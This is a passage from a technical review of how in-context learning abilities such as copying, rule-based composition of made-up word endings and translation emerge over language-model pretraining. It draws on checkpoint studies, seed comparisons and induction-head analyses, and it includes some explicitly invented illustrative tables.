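The standard for copying is also low. At the first checkpoint of the 1B model, the margin on prompts with repeated labels was 0.11 nats, which makes the right label only 1.12 times as probable as the wrong one. The model had learned to answer with a label from the prompt but hardly preferred the right one, much like Singh and colleagues' small transformer on its first plateau.

### How much a few checkpoints can show

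Public checkpoints from early in training could show when copying begins. Gao and Gao's first checkpoint gives only the latest point at which it could have begun. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps up to about 76 billion tokens. These end too early to show when withholding appears in that model.

The last checkpoints that Gao and Gao tested also come before the end of OLMo-2's training, which has a second stage on different data. On another in-context task, *From Copying to Composition* found that OLMo-2-7B ranked the right answer first on 53% of prompts at the end of the first stage and on 69% after the second. Retrieval by class could appear in the 1B model during the second stage, so "never" here means not within 4 trillion tokens of first-stage training.

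More seriously, an ability can disappear between neighbouring checkpoints and then return. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo3-32B simple sums in which the answers to the examples were 1, 2 and 3, but the correct answer to the last sum was not 4. Accuracy was 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. The models also switched back and forth when the examples had reversed labels, such as "negative" for favourable reviews. Accuracy on ordinary versions of these tasks remained stable.

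If retrieval with invented labels is as unsteady, a test at five or six checkpoints could miss it or find it by luck. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) give some reason to suspect that it is in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They replaced the labels of 16 classification datasets with symbols and tested 17 checkpoints each of Pythia, OLMo-7B and several other models. Accuracy fluctuated during training and often fell when the models got better at using prior knowledge of the task.

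Wang and colleagues interpret the opposite movements as competition between two abilities. That interpretation is doubtful, because two unrelated fluctuating quantities would also move in opposite directions about half the time. For Pythia-6.9B, the share of opposite movements was 12.5% with 8 checkpoints and 53% with 32. The fluctuations alone make a single early or late success hard to interpret.

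### Whether the parts had to form in this order

Gao and Gao argue that the dependencies require this order. They say a model can't gate a readout before it has something to copy, so copying must come before withholding. They also say it can't match by class before the labels contain a class, so the components that write the class must form before those that read it. Both points are plausible, but they don't imply the full order, because neither puts withholding before retrieval.

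The second point also concerns parts that Gao and Gao did not follow through training. At each checkpoint they measured the model's answers and the effect of the duplicate-token heads, but not how much class information the labels held or where the readers attended. The parts of a circuit also need not form in the order in which the finished circuit uses them. In Muşat and colleagues' simplified transformer, the output step formed first and attention to the previous item last, although the finished circuit uses them in the opposite order.

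The claim that retrieval appears after some use of the labels alone has better support, since Minegishi and colleagues' small transformer used the labels before it connected them to their items. Their task differs from Gao and Gao's, but both require a model to connect a label to what came before it.

Gao and Gao also built the circuit in small transformers. They first set the weights of a three-layer model by hand. This model reproduced both retrieval and the gate, which showed that the proposed parts are sufficient. They then trained a four-layer model with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Each sentence consisted of three artificial words that shared exactly one hidden class, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt.

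The trained model learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 steps. Its representation of each label included the class of the preceding sentence, and one or two attention heads in the last layer retrieved that information. The model had no gate that made retrieval depend on whether a label had repeated. Retrieval worked equally well with and without repetition, both when training included the two kinds of prompt and when labels always repeated in training.

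Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that when no label repeated, the right answer was a random label that the examples had not used, which retrieval could never give. Four of five models learned this version of the task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were 8.7 to 9.1 nats when labels repeated and 1.8 to 2.3 when they did not. Adding or removing the signal only partly changed the answers, and the direction of the change differed between models.

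These results count against the strong version of the claim about order. A transformer can retrieve by class without ever learning to withhold, so withholding is not a prerequisite. Whether it develops depends on the training data. Ordinary text may favor learning to withhold early, because arrows and repeated words seldom mark a classification task there, but that order would come from the text rather than the circuit. The published results for the small models cover only the end of training, so they don't show whether the gate formed before or after the readers.

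Model size alone doesn't explain why OLMo-2 1B failed, because Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen3 models at every size they tested, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters. Their prompts had 12 examples with repeated labels, which makes the task easier. When the labels were ordinary words, increasing the model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the part of the margin that followed the examples from 1.07 to 3.90 nats, and the part that followed the words' meaning from 1.10 to 2.85 nats. The larger model could therefore follow reversed labels that the smaller one could not, although both had readers, brakes and a working gate.

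Likewise, an ability might appear late in training because existing readers become strong enough to outweigh other influences, rather than because a new part forms. To test this in OLMo-2 1B, researchers could write the class into its labels by hand, as Gao and Gao did for letter counts, and measure whether anything in the later layers reads it.

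## Completing a pattern by rule instead of copying the nearest example

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the right label is always in the prompt, so a model only has to find it. *From Copying to Composition* uses a harder task, in which the prompt contains every piece of the right answer but not the whole answer. Minglai Yang and colleagues designed the task so that copying gives a different answer from assembling the pieces, then tracked both strategies during training.

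### The missing word

The task resembles a 1958 test in which the psychologist Jean Berko asked children to add English endings to made-up words such as "wug". Here the endings are made up too:

| Line | What it shows |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | "small" adds "il" |
| big trum = trum-or | "big" adds "or" |
| one fen = fen-um | "one" adds "um" |
| many pab = pab-nak | "many" adds "nak" |
| small one gib = gib-il-um | A combination |
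| small many vok = vok-il-nak | A combination |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | A combination |
| big many wug = ? | The missing combination |

Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings of "zud-or-um", the example that shares "big" with the question, gives "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues call that example the closest, wherever it appears in the prompt. They used new words and endings in every prompt, so memorising them doesn't help.

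A literal induction head favours the wrong answer. Once the model has written "wug-or-", the only earlier "or-" is in "zud-or-um", so a head that matches the last two tokens promotes "um". To write "nak", the model still has to retrieve the ending from the prompt, but by matching the value requested in the question, "many", instead of the preceding text.

### The margin and the source of control

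The margin here compares the right word with the copied word:

$$m=\log P(\text{wug-or-nak})-\log P(\text{wug-or-um})$$

P(copy) is the copied word's share of the probability that the two words have between them:

$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{P(\text{wug-or-um})}{P(\text{wug-or-um})+P(\text{wug-or-nak})}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

If the right word has a probability of 0.02 and the copied word 0.06, the margin is −1.10 nats and P(copy) is 0.75, so a high P(copy) doesn't mean the model usually writes the copied word. Pythia-410M has a P(copy) of 0.91 but writes the copied word on only 13% of prompts and stops after one ending on 56%.

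To find out which part of the prompt controls the answer, the researchers blocked attention from the answer's position to particular tokens. In one test they blocked the closest ending, the "um" in "zud-or-um". In another they blocked the requested value, the word "many" in the question. They compared the resulting changes in the margin, averaged over prompts:

$$D=\text{mean}\big(|\Delta m_{\text{closest ending}}|-|\Delta m_{\text{requested value}}|\big)$$

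A positive $D$ means the closest ending influences the choice between the two words more than the requested value does, and a negative $D$ means the reverse. Blocking the closest ending raised Pythia-2.8B's margin from −2.1 to +2.6 nats, and blocking the requested value lowered Qwen3-8B's from +8.9 to −1.5 nats. Both changes reversed the model's preference.

$D$ is less independent of the margin than it looks. Suppose that the requested value adds $q$ to the margin, the closest ending subtracts $c$, and nothing else matters. Then $m=q-c$ and $D=c-q$, which is simply $-m$. The measured values come close to this:

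| Model | Margin | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | −2.1 | +2.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +8.9 | −9.5 |

A change in the sign of $D$ during training may therefore mean little more than that the model has begun to rank the right word above the copied one. The blocking experiments add evidence about which parts of the prompt this ranking depends on.

### Seventeen finished models

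Of 17 finished models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30, and three were in between. These are some of the results:

| Model | P(copy) | Right word ranks first of four (%) | Model writes the right word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 95 | 72 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11 | 1 |
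| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100 | 93 |

Size doesn't explain why some models copy the nearest example and others apply the rule. Pythia-12B copies, while Qwen3-1.7B applies the rule with about a seventh as many parameters. Within the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, however, larger models copy less.

A model apparently needs both enough parameters and enough training to complete a pattern by rule. The Pythia models may have stopped training too early. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023), compared with 4.05 trillion for OLMo-2-7B (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025) and more than 30 trillion for the Qwen3 models (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). But Qwen2.5-0.5B copies the nearest example as much as the Pythia models do, even though the Qwen2.5 corpus contains 18 trillion tokens (*Language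 Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, 2026).

The Pythia models can use the requested value to select a combination already shown in the prompt, but they rarely build a new one. The researchers replaced the internal state at the word "many" with the state from a prompt that asked for "one", or the reverse, and checked whether the model wrote the word for the new request. The Pythia models did so on 59% to 69% of prompts when the prompt had already shown the needed combination on another word. When it had not, they did so on at most 8%, compared with 26% to 91% for the models that apply the rule.

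### Several onsets for one task

Yang and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B most closely. The onsets below come from curves fitted to the results, except for the change in control, which they located between two checkpoints. The stem is the made-up word without its endings.

| What the model does | Criterion | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Begins its answer with the right stem | 85% of prompts | 11 |
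| Gives the right ending for "small" or "big" alone | 70% | 76 |
| Writes a combination shown on another stem | 50% | 224 |
| Gives the right ending for "one" or "many" alone | 70% | 338 |
| Depends more on the requested value than on the closest ending | $D$ below 0 | 336–630 |
| Ranks the missing combination first of four | Above 25% | 1,464 |
| Writes the missing combination | 15% | 3,586 |

The date for ranking is uncertain, since a second set of prompts gave 1.79 trillion tokens. The last two criteria are also low. When the first stage of training ended, at 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still wrote the missing combination on only 17% of prompts, so a criterion of 50% would give no onset for writing it in that stage.

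A single gradual change can produce several of these onsets, because each test compares the right word with more rivals. These are invented probabilities for one prompt at three checkpoints:

| Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| wug-or-nak (right) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| wug-or-um (copied) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| wug-il-nak | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| wug-il-um | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| wug-or (stops early) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

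At checkpoint A, the model ranks the right word above the copied word but not above "wug-il-nak", so it passes only the two-choice test. At B, it also passes the four-choice test by ranking the right word first, but if it wrote freely, it would stop at "wug-or". It would write the right word only at C. No new mechanism has to form between A and C to produce these different results.

Psychologists have found a similar difference between selecting and producing in infants, who at six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested ten checkpoints of the older OLMo 7B on digit puzzles. The model improved earlier in training when they compared the probabilities of given answers than when it had to write the answer. They suggest that comparing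 answers requires a less precise probability distribution than writing one does. This difference in task demands could account for part of the lag between ranking the missing combination and writing it.

When a model must select an answer by giving a letter such as A or B, it also has to connect letters to answers. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that its model acquired this skill only at around 1 trillion tokens. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), another OLMo model's accuracy on a simple lettered test rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. Yang and colleagues avoided this complication by comparing the probabilities of the complete words.

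OLMo-2-7B seems to stop after one ending mainly when it has no complete example to follow. The released model wrote the missing combination on 30% of prompts and stopped after one ending on 63%, but an early checkpoint could already write words with two endings when the prompt had shown the combination. The form of the answer therefore can't be the whole explanation for this model either.

### Parts that were ready before their combination

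Yang and colleagues emphasise that the model could do each part of the task long before it could combine them. By 338 billion tokens, it could repeat the stem, find either ending and write combinations it had seen. It ranked the missing combination first more often than chance only after more than a trillion further tokens.

Some delay is expected when several steps must all succeed. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image-generating models, explains the late appearance of combined abilities this way. But the effect is too small to explain the delay here. If the three parts succeeded independently at the rates in the table, the model would write the right word on at least 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 42% of prompts at 338 billion tokens. It did not reach 15% until 3.6 trillion tokens.

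This favours the composition explanation, although nobody has identified the component that arrived late. At each checkpoint, the researchers selected the five heads that contributed most directly to the right word. Their contribution was near zero until 336 billion tokens, 0.30 nats at 630 billion, and above 0.6 only after 2.5 trillion. However, when they swapped the prompts used to select heads with those used to measure them, these heads overtook the copy-favouring ones at 1.68 trillion tokens instead of 630 billion. The five heads did not account for most of the effect of blocking attention in any of the models.

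Changing the symbols makes the delay harder to interpret. Another version of the task uses a "codebook" prompt that gives each value a two-character code, and the model combines two codes without attaching them to a made-up word. The rule is the same, but according to the fitted curves, OLMo-2-7B began ranking the missing combination above chance at 143 billion tokens and writing it at 131 billion. The requested value first outweighed the closest example at 168 billion. These three onsets are too close together to put in order.

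So the model could combine two definitions from a prompt about ten times earlier in training than the task with endings suggests, as the task-demand explanation predicts for an easier task. Using codes may also change the problem, since the model no longer has to carry a new stem through the answer. But the lack of a general ability to combine definitions can't explain the long delay in the original version.

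Accuracy also depends on how the tokenizer divides words. The researchers built a version of the task from real noun endings in Southern Quechua, a language of the Andes. When each ending was a separate token, four Qwen models ranked the right word first on 83% to 100% of prompts. In standard spelling, where the tokenizer often merges an ending with part of the noun, none exceeded 42%.

### The order in other training runs

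The researchers screened 16 other released models and chose six whose training to follow. With 11 older series, including OLMo-2-7B, this made 17 training runs. Seven ended above chance at ranking the missing combination, and these are the first checkpoints, in billions of tokens, at which each passed three criteria:

| Run | $D$ below 0 | P(copy) below 0.5 | Ranking above 25% | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
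| OLMo-2-7B | 630 | 630 | 1,700 | None |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 | 1,300 | 1,300 | None |
| Comma-v0.1 | 545 | 818 | 818 | None |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 | 2,500 | 2,500 | $D$ briefly positive again at 630 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1,900 | 1,900 | 4,100 | Closest ending later regains influence |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 838 | 838 | 2,000 | $D$ stays near zero until 2,300 |
| Marin-8B | By 2,700 | By 2,700 | By 2,700 | First public checkpoint is too late |

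In OLMo-3-7B, Comma and OLMo-2-13B, $D$ became negative well before the model preferred the right word to the copied one, so in those runs $D$ was not simply the margin with its sign reversed. None of the ten runs that ended below chance kept a negative $D$.

The order is therefore common among successful runs, but the evidence for it is limited. Only three of the 17 runs show it without a complication, and two of those three models come from the same developer, the Allen Institute for AI. In OLMo-7B-0424, the requested value gained lasting control only after accuracy had passed chance.

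The shift from copying to following the question is specific to a task, so a model that passes these criteria on one task may still copy on others. Wen and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B, which had one of the three clearest runs, on prompts where all the solved examples happened to have the same answer but the last question had a different one. Its accuracy on letter counting stayed near zero throughout pretraining.

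### Suppressing the copied answer

Yang and colleagues tested whether the Pythia models could build the right word but induction heads interfered. They took the 16 heads with the highest induction scores in Pythia-2.8B and replaced their outputs at the answer's position with outputs from other prompts. Given the correct beginning "wug-or-", the model then chose the right next ending on 49% of prompts, up from 18%. When it had to write the whole word, it succeeded on only 11%, up from 5%. Its success with combinations that the prompt had shown fell from 81% to 56%.

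Induction heads pull this model towards the copied word, and they also help it with combinations it has seen. Removing them harmed copying and slightly helped rule-following, which resembles what the misattribution explanation predicts. However, the researchers tested this only on Pythia models, which can hardly do the task. Finding out whether successful rule-following depends on induction heads would require ablating them in a model such as Qwen3-8B.

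Discouraging copying during training did not produce the right answer either. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, for about a billion more tokens while penalising the ten heads that most favoured the copied word for attending to the closest ending. The heads' attention to that ending fell from about 0.3 to below 0.01, but P(copy) remained above 0.5 and the model never wrote the missing combination. The penalty started late in training, so it was a weaker intervention than that of Şahin and colleagues, who removed the reward for copying from the start.

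Suppression works better when the right answer is already in the prompt. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", but early in training the models ranked "John" higher because some heads promote the repeated name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranked the right name higher on only 32% of prompts.

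Dahiya and Blondin then took a head that lowers the repeated name's logit in the finished model and copied its weights into the early checkpoint. Accuracy rose to 69%. In three Pythia models, this transplant closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name. Adding the late-developing head early thus produced much of the ability, as the composition explanation predicts. With "John" suppressed, the model could fall back on "Mary" because that name was already in the prompt. Suppression can't help in the same way with "wug-or-nak", which doesn't appear in the prompt.

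### What practice added

SmolLM2-1.7B learned to give the right answer with practice. The researchers trained it on a further billion tokens, replacing 3% of the text with artificial documents that define endings, ask for combinations and give the answers. After 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them from these documents, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to near zero and the model wrote the missing combination on 56% of prompts. By the end it did so on 99%. Ordinary passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect, and models trained on them wrote the right word on about 1% of prompts.

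In an experiment with SmolLM2-360M, models learned to write missing combinations without practising them. Two models were trained on documents whose questions covered only combinations already shown on another stem in the same document. They wrote the missing combination on 65% and 77% of prompts, compared with 71% and 84% for models that had also practised missing ones. The improvement came from repeatedly answering questions from definitions that held only within one document.

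Such practice helped mainly with the kind of task practised. Yang and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises, rewritten from real documents, that define a label or term and then ask a question about it. Accuracy at classifying texts with made-up labels rose by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset and 17.2 on another, but the model got no better at the task with endings. Since both tasks require a model to follow definitions in the prompt, this result counts against the idea that both depend on a single mechanism that is either present or absent. However, two tasks could share a mechanism and still require separate practice in using it.

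Training directly on the task also removed the order seen in pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy at ranking the missing combination passed chance at step 10 or 20 and exceeded 90% by step 50, after at most 1,600 prompts. $D$ became negative at step 20, so control by the requested value did not clearly come first. A model therefore doesn't need a long period of control without accuracy. That period depends on what training rewards, and predicting ordinary text seldom requires combining freshly invented endings. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) likewise found that the order in which small transformers learned combinations of functions depended entirely on the training data.

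Pythia-1.4B learned quickly during fine-tuning, which suggests that it was missing little. It may have already had the parts of the circuit and needed only to connect them, since Singh and colleagues' small transformer also learned any one part of its circuit quickly once the other parts worked. Pythia-1.4B may instead have already been able to combine endings and learned only what kind of answer the prompt called for.

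One fine-tuning run, in which the researchers asked only for combinations that the prompt had shown, makes that second possibility less likely. After 250 steps, or 8,000 such prompts, the model's P(copy) for missing combinations was still 0.83, and the closest ending still controlled its answer. By step 500, the requested value controlled the answer instead, and from step 1,000 the model ranked the missing combination first on 70% to 78% of prompts. Familiarity with the form of the answer was not enough at first, and the model learned to combine the endings only with further practice.

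## Whether the order holds across models, random seeds and thresholds

Most of the lags described so far come from a single training run of each model. Körner and colleagues trained their translation model once, and Yin and Steinhardt followed one run of each Pythia model. If the same model, trained again, learned to translate before it learned to copy, the lag would be an accident of the first run and would not need a developmental explanation.

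### The order of 91 tasks in ten models

Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their 53 simple tasks include copying a string, changing its case, forming plurals, naming capital cities and translating words between English and French or Spanish. Most of their 38 composite tasks chain simple ones, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. They followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters for up to a trillion tokens of training, and added a tenth, Pythia-2.8B, when they compared the orders.

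Copying appeared first. Working out whom a pronoun refers to also came early, followed by changes of case, then plurals and other word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. To compare two models, the researchers ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%, then calculated the rank correlation. The mean over the 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the values ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The lowest was for the pair that differed most in size, Pythia-410M and OLMo-2-13B. OLMo-2-7B had a correlation of 0.92 with Crystal, which a different group trained largely on code, so models can agree without sharing a developer or a dataset.

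The correlation may overstate the agreement because of how it treats tasks that a model never learns. Liu and colleagues put all of these at the end of the order with the same rank. Suppose that two models learn the same 50 of 100 tasks, in completely unrelated orders, and never learn the other 50. Each unlearned task gets the rank 75.5, and the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{625}{625+104}\approx 0.86$$

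where 625 is the variance in rank between learned and unlearned tasks, and 104 is the variance from the order of the learned ones. These two models would agree only about which tasks are too hard.

Some of the 91 tasks did stay unlearned. About a dozen composites end with spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on these was usually zero throughout training. But if unlearned tasks produced most of the agreement, lowering the threshold should reduce the agreement, because fewer tasks would count as unlearned. With a threshold of 50%, the mean correlation was slightly higher, at 0.86.

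A more serious limit is that the checkpoints are too far apart to show what happens in the early period when induction heads form. The study used about 20 checkpoints per model and reports a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues note in *PolyPythias* (2025) that other kinds of head, such as those that suppress copying, also form early in Pythia models, between about 2 and 10 billion tokens. The study therefore can't show whether copying came before changing case, or whether either ability required induction heads to form first. It can establish only lags longer than the gap between checkpoints.

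Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, reused the tasks with checkpoints only about 1.6 billion tokens apart. They trained a model with 254 million parameters four times, each time on 100 billion tokens of English. One run started from random weights. The other three started from models already trained on artificial symbols, one on logical derivations, one on formal languages such as nested brackets, and one on the results of procedures such as sorting. The model trained first on logical derivations reached a mean accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the model that started from random weights.

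Despite this large difference in speed, the orders in which the four models learned the tasks correlated at 0.56 to 0.90. Each correlation covers only 10 to 15 tasks, and each condition had one run. The 17 tasks in this analysis exclude translation, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models that began with symbols reached 80%. The result supports a stable order among copying, word forms and reading comprehension, but does not test the lag between copying and translation.

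### Composite tasks that come before their parts

If models build complex abilities out of simpler ones, a composite task should not appear before its components. Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composites followed this rule, while 19 appeared before one of their components and 3 before both, a violation rate of 29%. Ties count as following the rule and are likely when checkpoints are widely spaced, so finer sampling might reveal more violations.

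The order is still far from random. If it were random, a composite would finish after both of its components a third of the time and before both a third of the time, whereas the observed shares were 71% and 4%.

The three composites that appeared before both components all involve finding a first letter. In the component test, the model has to give the first letter of a whole sentence, whereas the composites start from a single word, so the supposed component may be harder than the step the composite needs. Some composites also allow a shortcut. For example, the Spanish for "hello" is "hola", so a model could give the correct first letter by taking it from the English word. These exceptions show how much the expected order depends on the researcher's analysis of a task, since two tasks that seem to share a step may not share it in the model.

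Liu and colleagues also predicted when a composite would develop without testing it during training. They recorded the model's average internal state on each task and assumed that tasks with similar states would have similar accuracy curves. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. However, they drew on other composites, including close relatives of the one being predicted, such as the same translation followed by a different change of case. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. The internal states also came from a whole layer in eight of the nine models, so these results are not evidence about FV heads in particular.

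### Fixed and relative thresholds

The agreement between models depends heavily on the criterion for an onset. These are the correlations for the 36 pairs among the original nine models:

| Criterion | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
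| 80% of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

A relative threshold measures when a curve approaches its own ceiling, and ceilings differ between weak and strong models. Here are invented accuracies, in per cent, for one model of each kind:

| Model and task | 20B | 40B | 60B | 80B | 100B | Onset at 50% | Onset at 80% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, copying | 90 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 20B | 20B |
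| Strong, plurals | 30 | 70 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 40B | 60B |
| Strong, translation | 10 | 30 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 60B | 80B |
| Weak, copying | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 95 | 40B | 80B |
| Weak, plurals | 10 | 30 | 55 | 58 | 60 | 60B | 60B |
| Weak, translation | 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Never | 40B |

With the fixed threshold, both models learn copying, then plurals, then translation. With the relative threshold, the strong model keeps this order and the weak model reverses it. The weak model never translates more than 10% of the words correctly, so it needs only 8% to pass the relative threshold for translation.

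If ceilings explain the disagreement, models of similar strength should agree even under relative thresholds, and they mostly do. With the threshold at 80% of the best accuracy, the correlation was 0.77 between OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-3-7B, but 0.08 between OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-1.4B. Almost every task also has an onset under a relative threshold, so the group of unlearned tasks that raised the correlations nearly disappears, which may explain part of the overall drop.

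Models tend to reach a fixed accuracy threshold later on tasks where their final accuracy is low, so the stable order partly reflects task difficulty. This makes it hard to regard the lag between copying and translation as an accident, but it doesn't favour any of the three explanations, because a missing component, missing vocabulary or a separate mechanism that develops slowly could each make translation late in every model.

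### Ten seeds for each model

Comparing different models can't show how much the timing varies by chance, because the models also differ in size, data and design. For that, researchers need several runs of the same model. Van der Wal and colleagues trained the five smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Every run had its own random seed, which determined the initial weights and how the training texts were shuffled and packed.

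In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these runs and the original ones to measure when four abilities appeared. They tested each ability with a single prompt and dated its onset to the first checkpoint where the correct token was the most probable.

| Ability | What the model has to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
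| Copying a string | The last character when a string occurs a second time | Some small models never learn it, but all ten runs do at 160 and at 410 million parameters |
| Repeating a word | "tion" after "atten-", when the word has occurred before | Appears early, even in small models |
| Completing a pattern | The next entry in a numbered list | Appears earlier in larger models |
| Identifying the indirect object | "Mary", after a sentence in which John gives something away | Often missing in most runs of models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 |

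Models of the same size began copying strings at widely different points in training, and larger models learned to do so earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to the initial weights, but the order of the training texts also differed between runs and may have contributed.

The first two abilities, repeating a word and copying a string, both need only literal copying. Yet small models that could repeat a word early in training could take much longer to learn to copy a string, or never learn to. So two tasks that both fit the simplest description of an induction head can be learned at different times, even if they don't differ in the knowledge or understanding of meaning they require.

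Even two examples of the same task had different onsets within one run. To see whether these examples relied on different heads, the researchers identified the 16 most important heads for each of two copying prompts in seven runs of Pythia-410M. On average, the two lists shared about six heads, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, though one run had ten shared heads and another had two. The researchers suggest that the model may learn the copying operation once but learn to apply it to different prompts at different times.

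The researchers describe the onsets as abrupt because the probability of the correct token stayed low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a fairly gradual change could look like a jump.

### Later attention patterns in an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what the model lacked just before the onset. They ran the first successful checkpoint on the prompt and recorded every head's attention weights. Next they ran the preceding checkpoint, which still failed, and replaced the weights of one head with the recorded ones. The output of that head at position $t$ became

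$$o_t=\sum_{t'\le t} a^{\text{late}}_{t,t'}\,v^{\text{early}}_{t'}$$

where $v_{t'}$ is the information that the head copies from position $t'$. The later checkpoint determined where the head attended, and the earlier one still determined what it copied and what the following layers did with it.

They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token, leaving out heads that were only learning to attend to the first position. They then replaced the weights of the highest-ranked heads together. With 16 heads replaced, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer had less effect. For string copying, the important heads included one that had begun to attend to the previous token and one that had begun to attend to the token to be copied, the two parts of an induction circuit.

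This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint could already copy a token and turn it into an answer, but did not attend to the right place. The result fits the composition explanation. It also resembles the experiment in which Singh and colleagues fixed a small transformer's attention on the right label, except that here the model needed no further training.

However, the test makes the ability appear at most one checkpoint earlier, so it doesn't show that a model much earlier in training could use the same attention patterns. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test, which makes a large combined effect more likely. In the 70-million-parameter model, the 16 heads are a third of all 48. The recorded weights also reflect any improvement in earlier layers, so the missing part could be in those layers rather than in the 16 heads.

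For three of the four abilities, the answer is already in the prompt, and the model mainly has to attend to it. In a translation prompt, a model with the right attention pattern would attend to "dog" but still have to produce "chien". The same test on translation would therefore be informative, because if later attention patterns enabled an early checkpoint to translate, it must already have known the vocabulary.

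### A stable order with variable timing

An order can be stable on average even if individual onsets vary a great deal. Suppose that the time $t_{ir}$ at which run $r$ learns task $i$ is

$$\log t_{ir}=a_r+\mu_i+\varepsilon_{ir}$$

where $a_r$ is lower for faster runs, $\mu_i$ is the typical onset of the task, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is chance. The first term has no effect on the order, so a large model can learn everything sooner and still learn it in the same sequence. If $\sigma_\mu$ is the spread of typical onsets across tasks and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the spread due to chance, the correlation between two runs is

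$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

A correlation of 0.81 requires only that $\sigma_\varepsilon$ be about 0.48 times $\sigma_\mu$, which leaves a lot of room for chance. If both are normally distributed, two tasks change places in a single run this often:

| Distance between typical onsets | Chance that the later task comes first |
|---|---|
| $2\sigma_\mu$ | 0.2% |
| $\sigma_\mu$ | 7% |
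| $0.5\sigma_\mu$ | 23% |
| $0.1\sigma_\mu$ | 44% |

Tasks that are far apart in the order almost always keep their relative positions, while neighbouring tasks often swap. An artificial task in the paper by Baherwani and colleagues is an extreme case. A one-layer transformer had to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. All 16 predictions were of the same kind and about equally hard. The model learned them one after another, with sudden drops in the loss, and the order differed between seeds.

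The same experiments suggest why the abilities appear earlier in larger models. Small transformers with more attention heads reached a lower loss in the same number of steps, perhaps because each head learns separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will learn a useful pattern early. Longer inputs made the patterns much harder to learn, which is consistent with the emergence times that Muşat and colleagues derived for induction. When the researchers pushed the heads' attention towards the correct bits, the model learned the task almost at once.

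Van der Wal and colleagues also found stable averages and variable details on multiple-choice tests. In all five sizes of Pythia, accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000, and runs of the same size had nearly equal scores, apart from two unstable runs of the largest model. But the runs often answered different questions correctly. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for identical answers), peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there for the rest of training.

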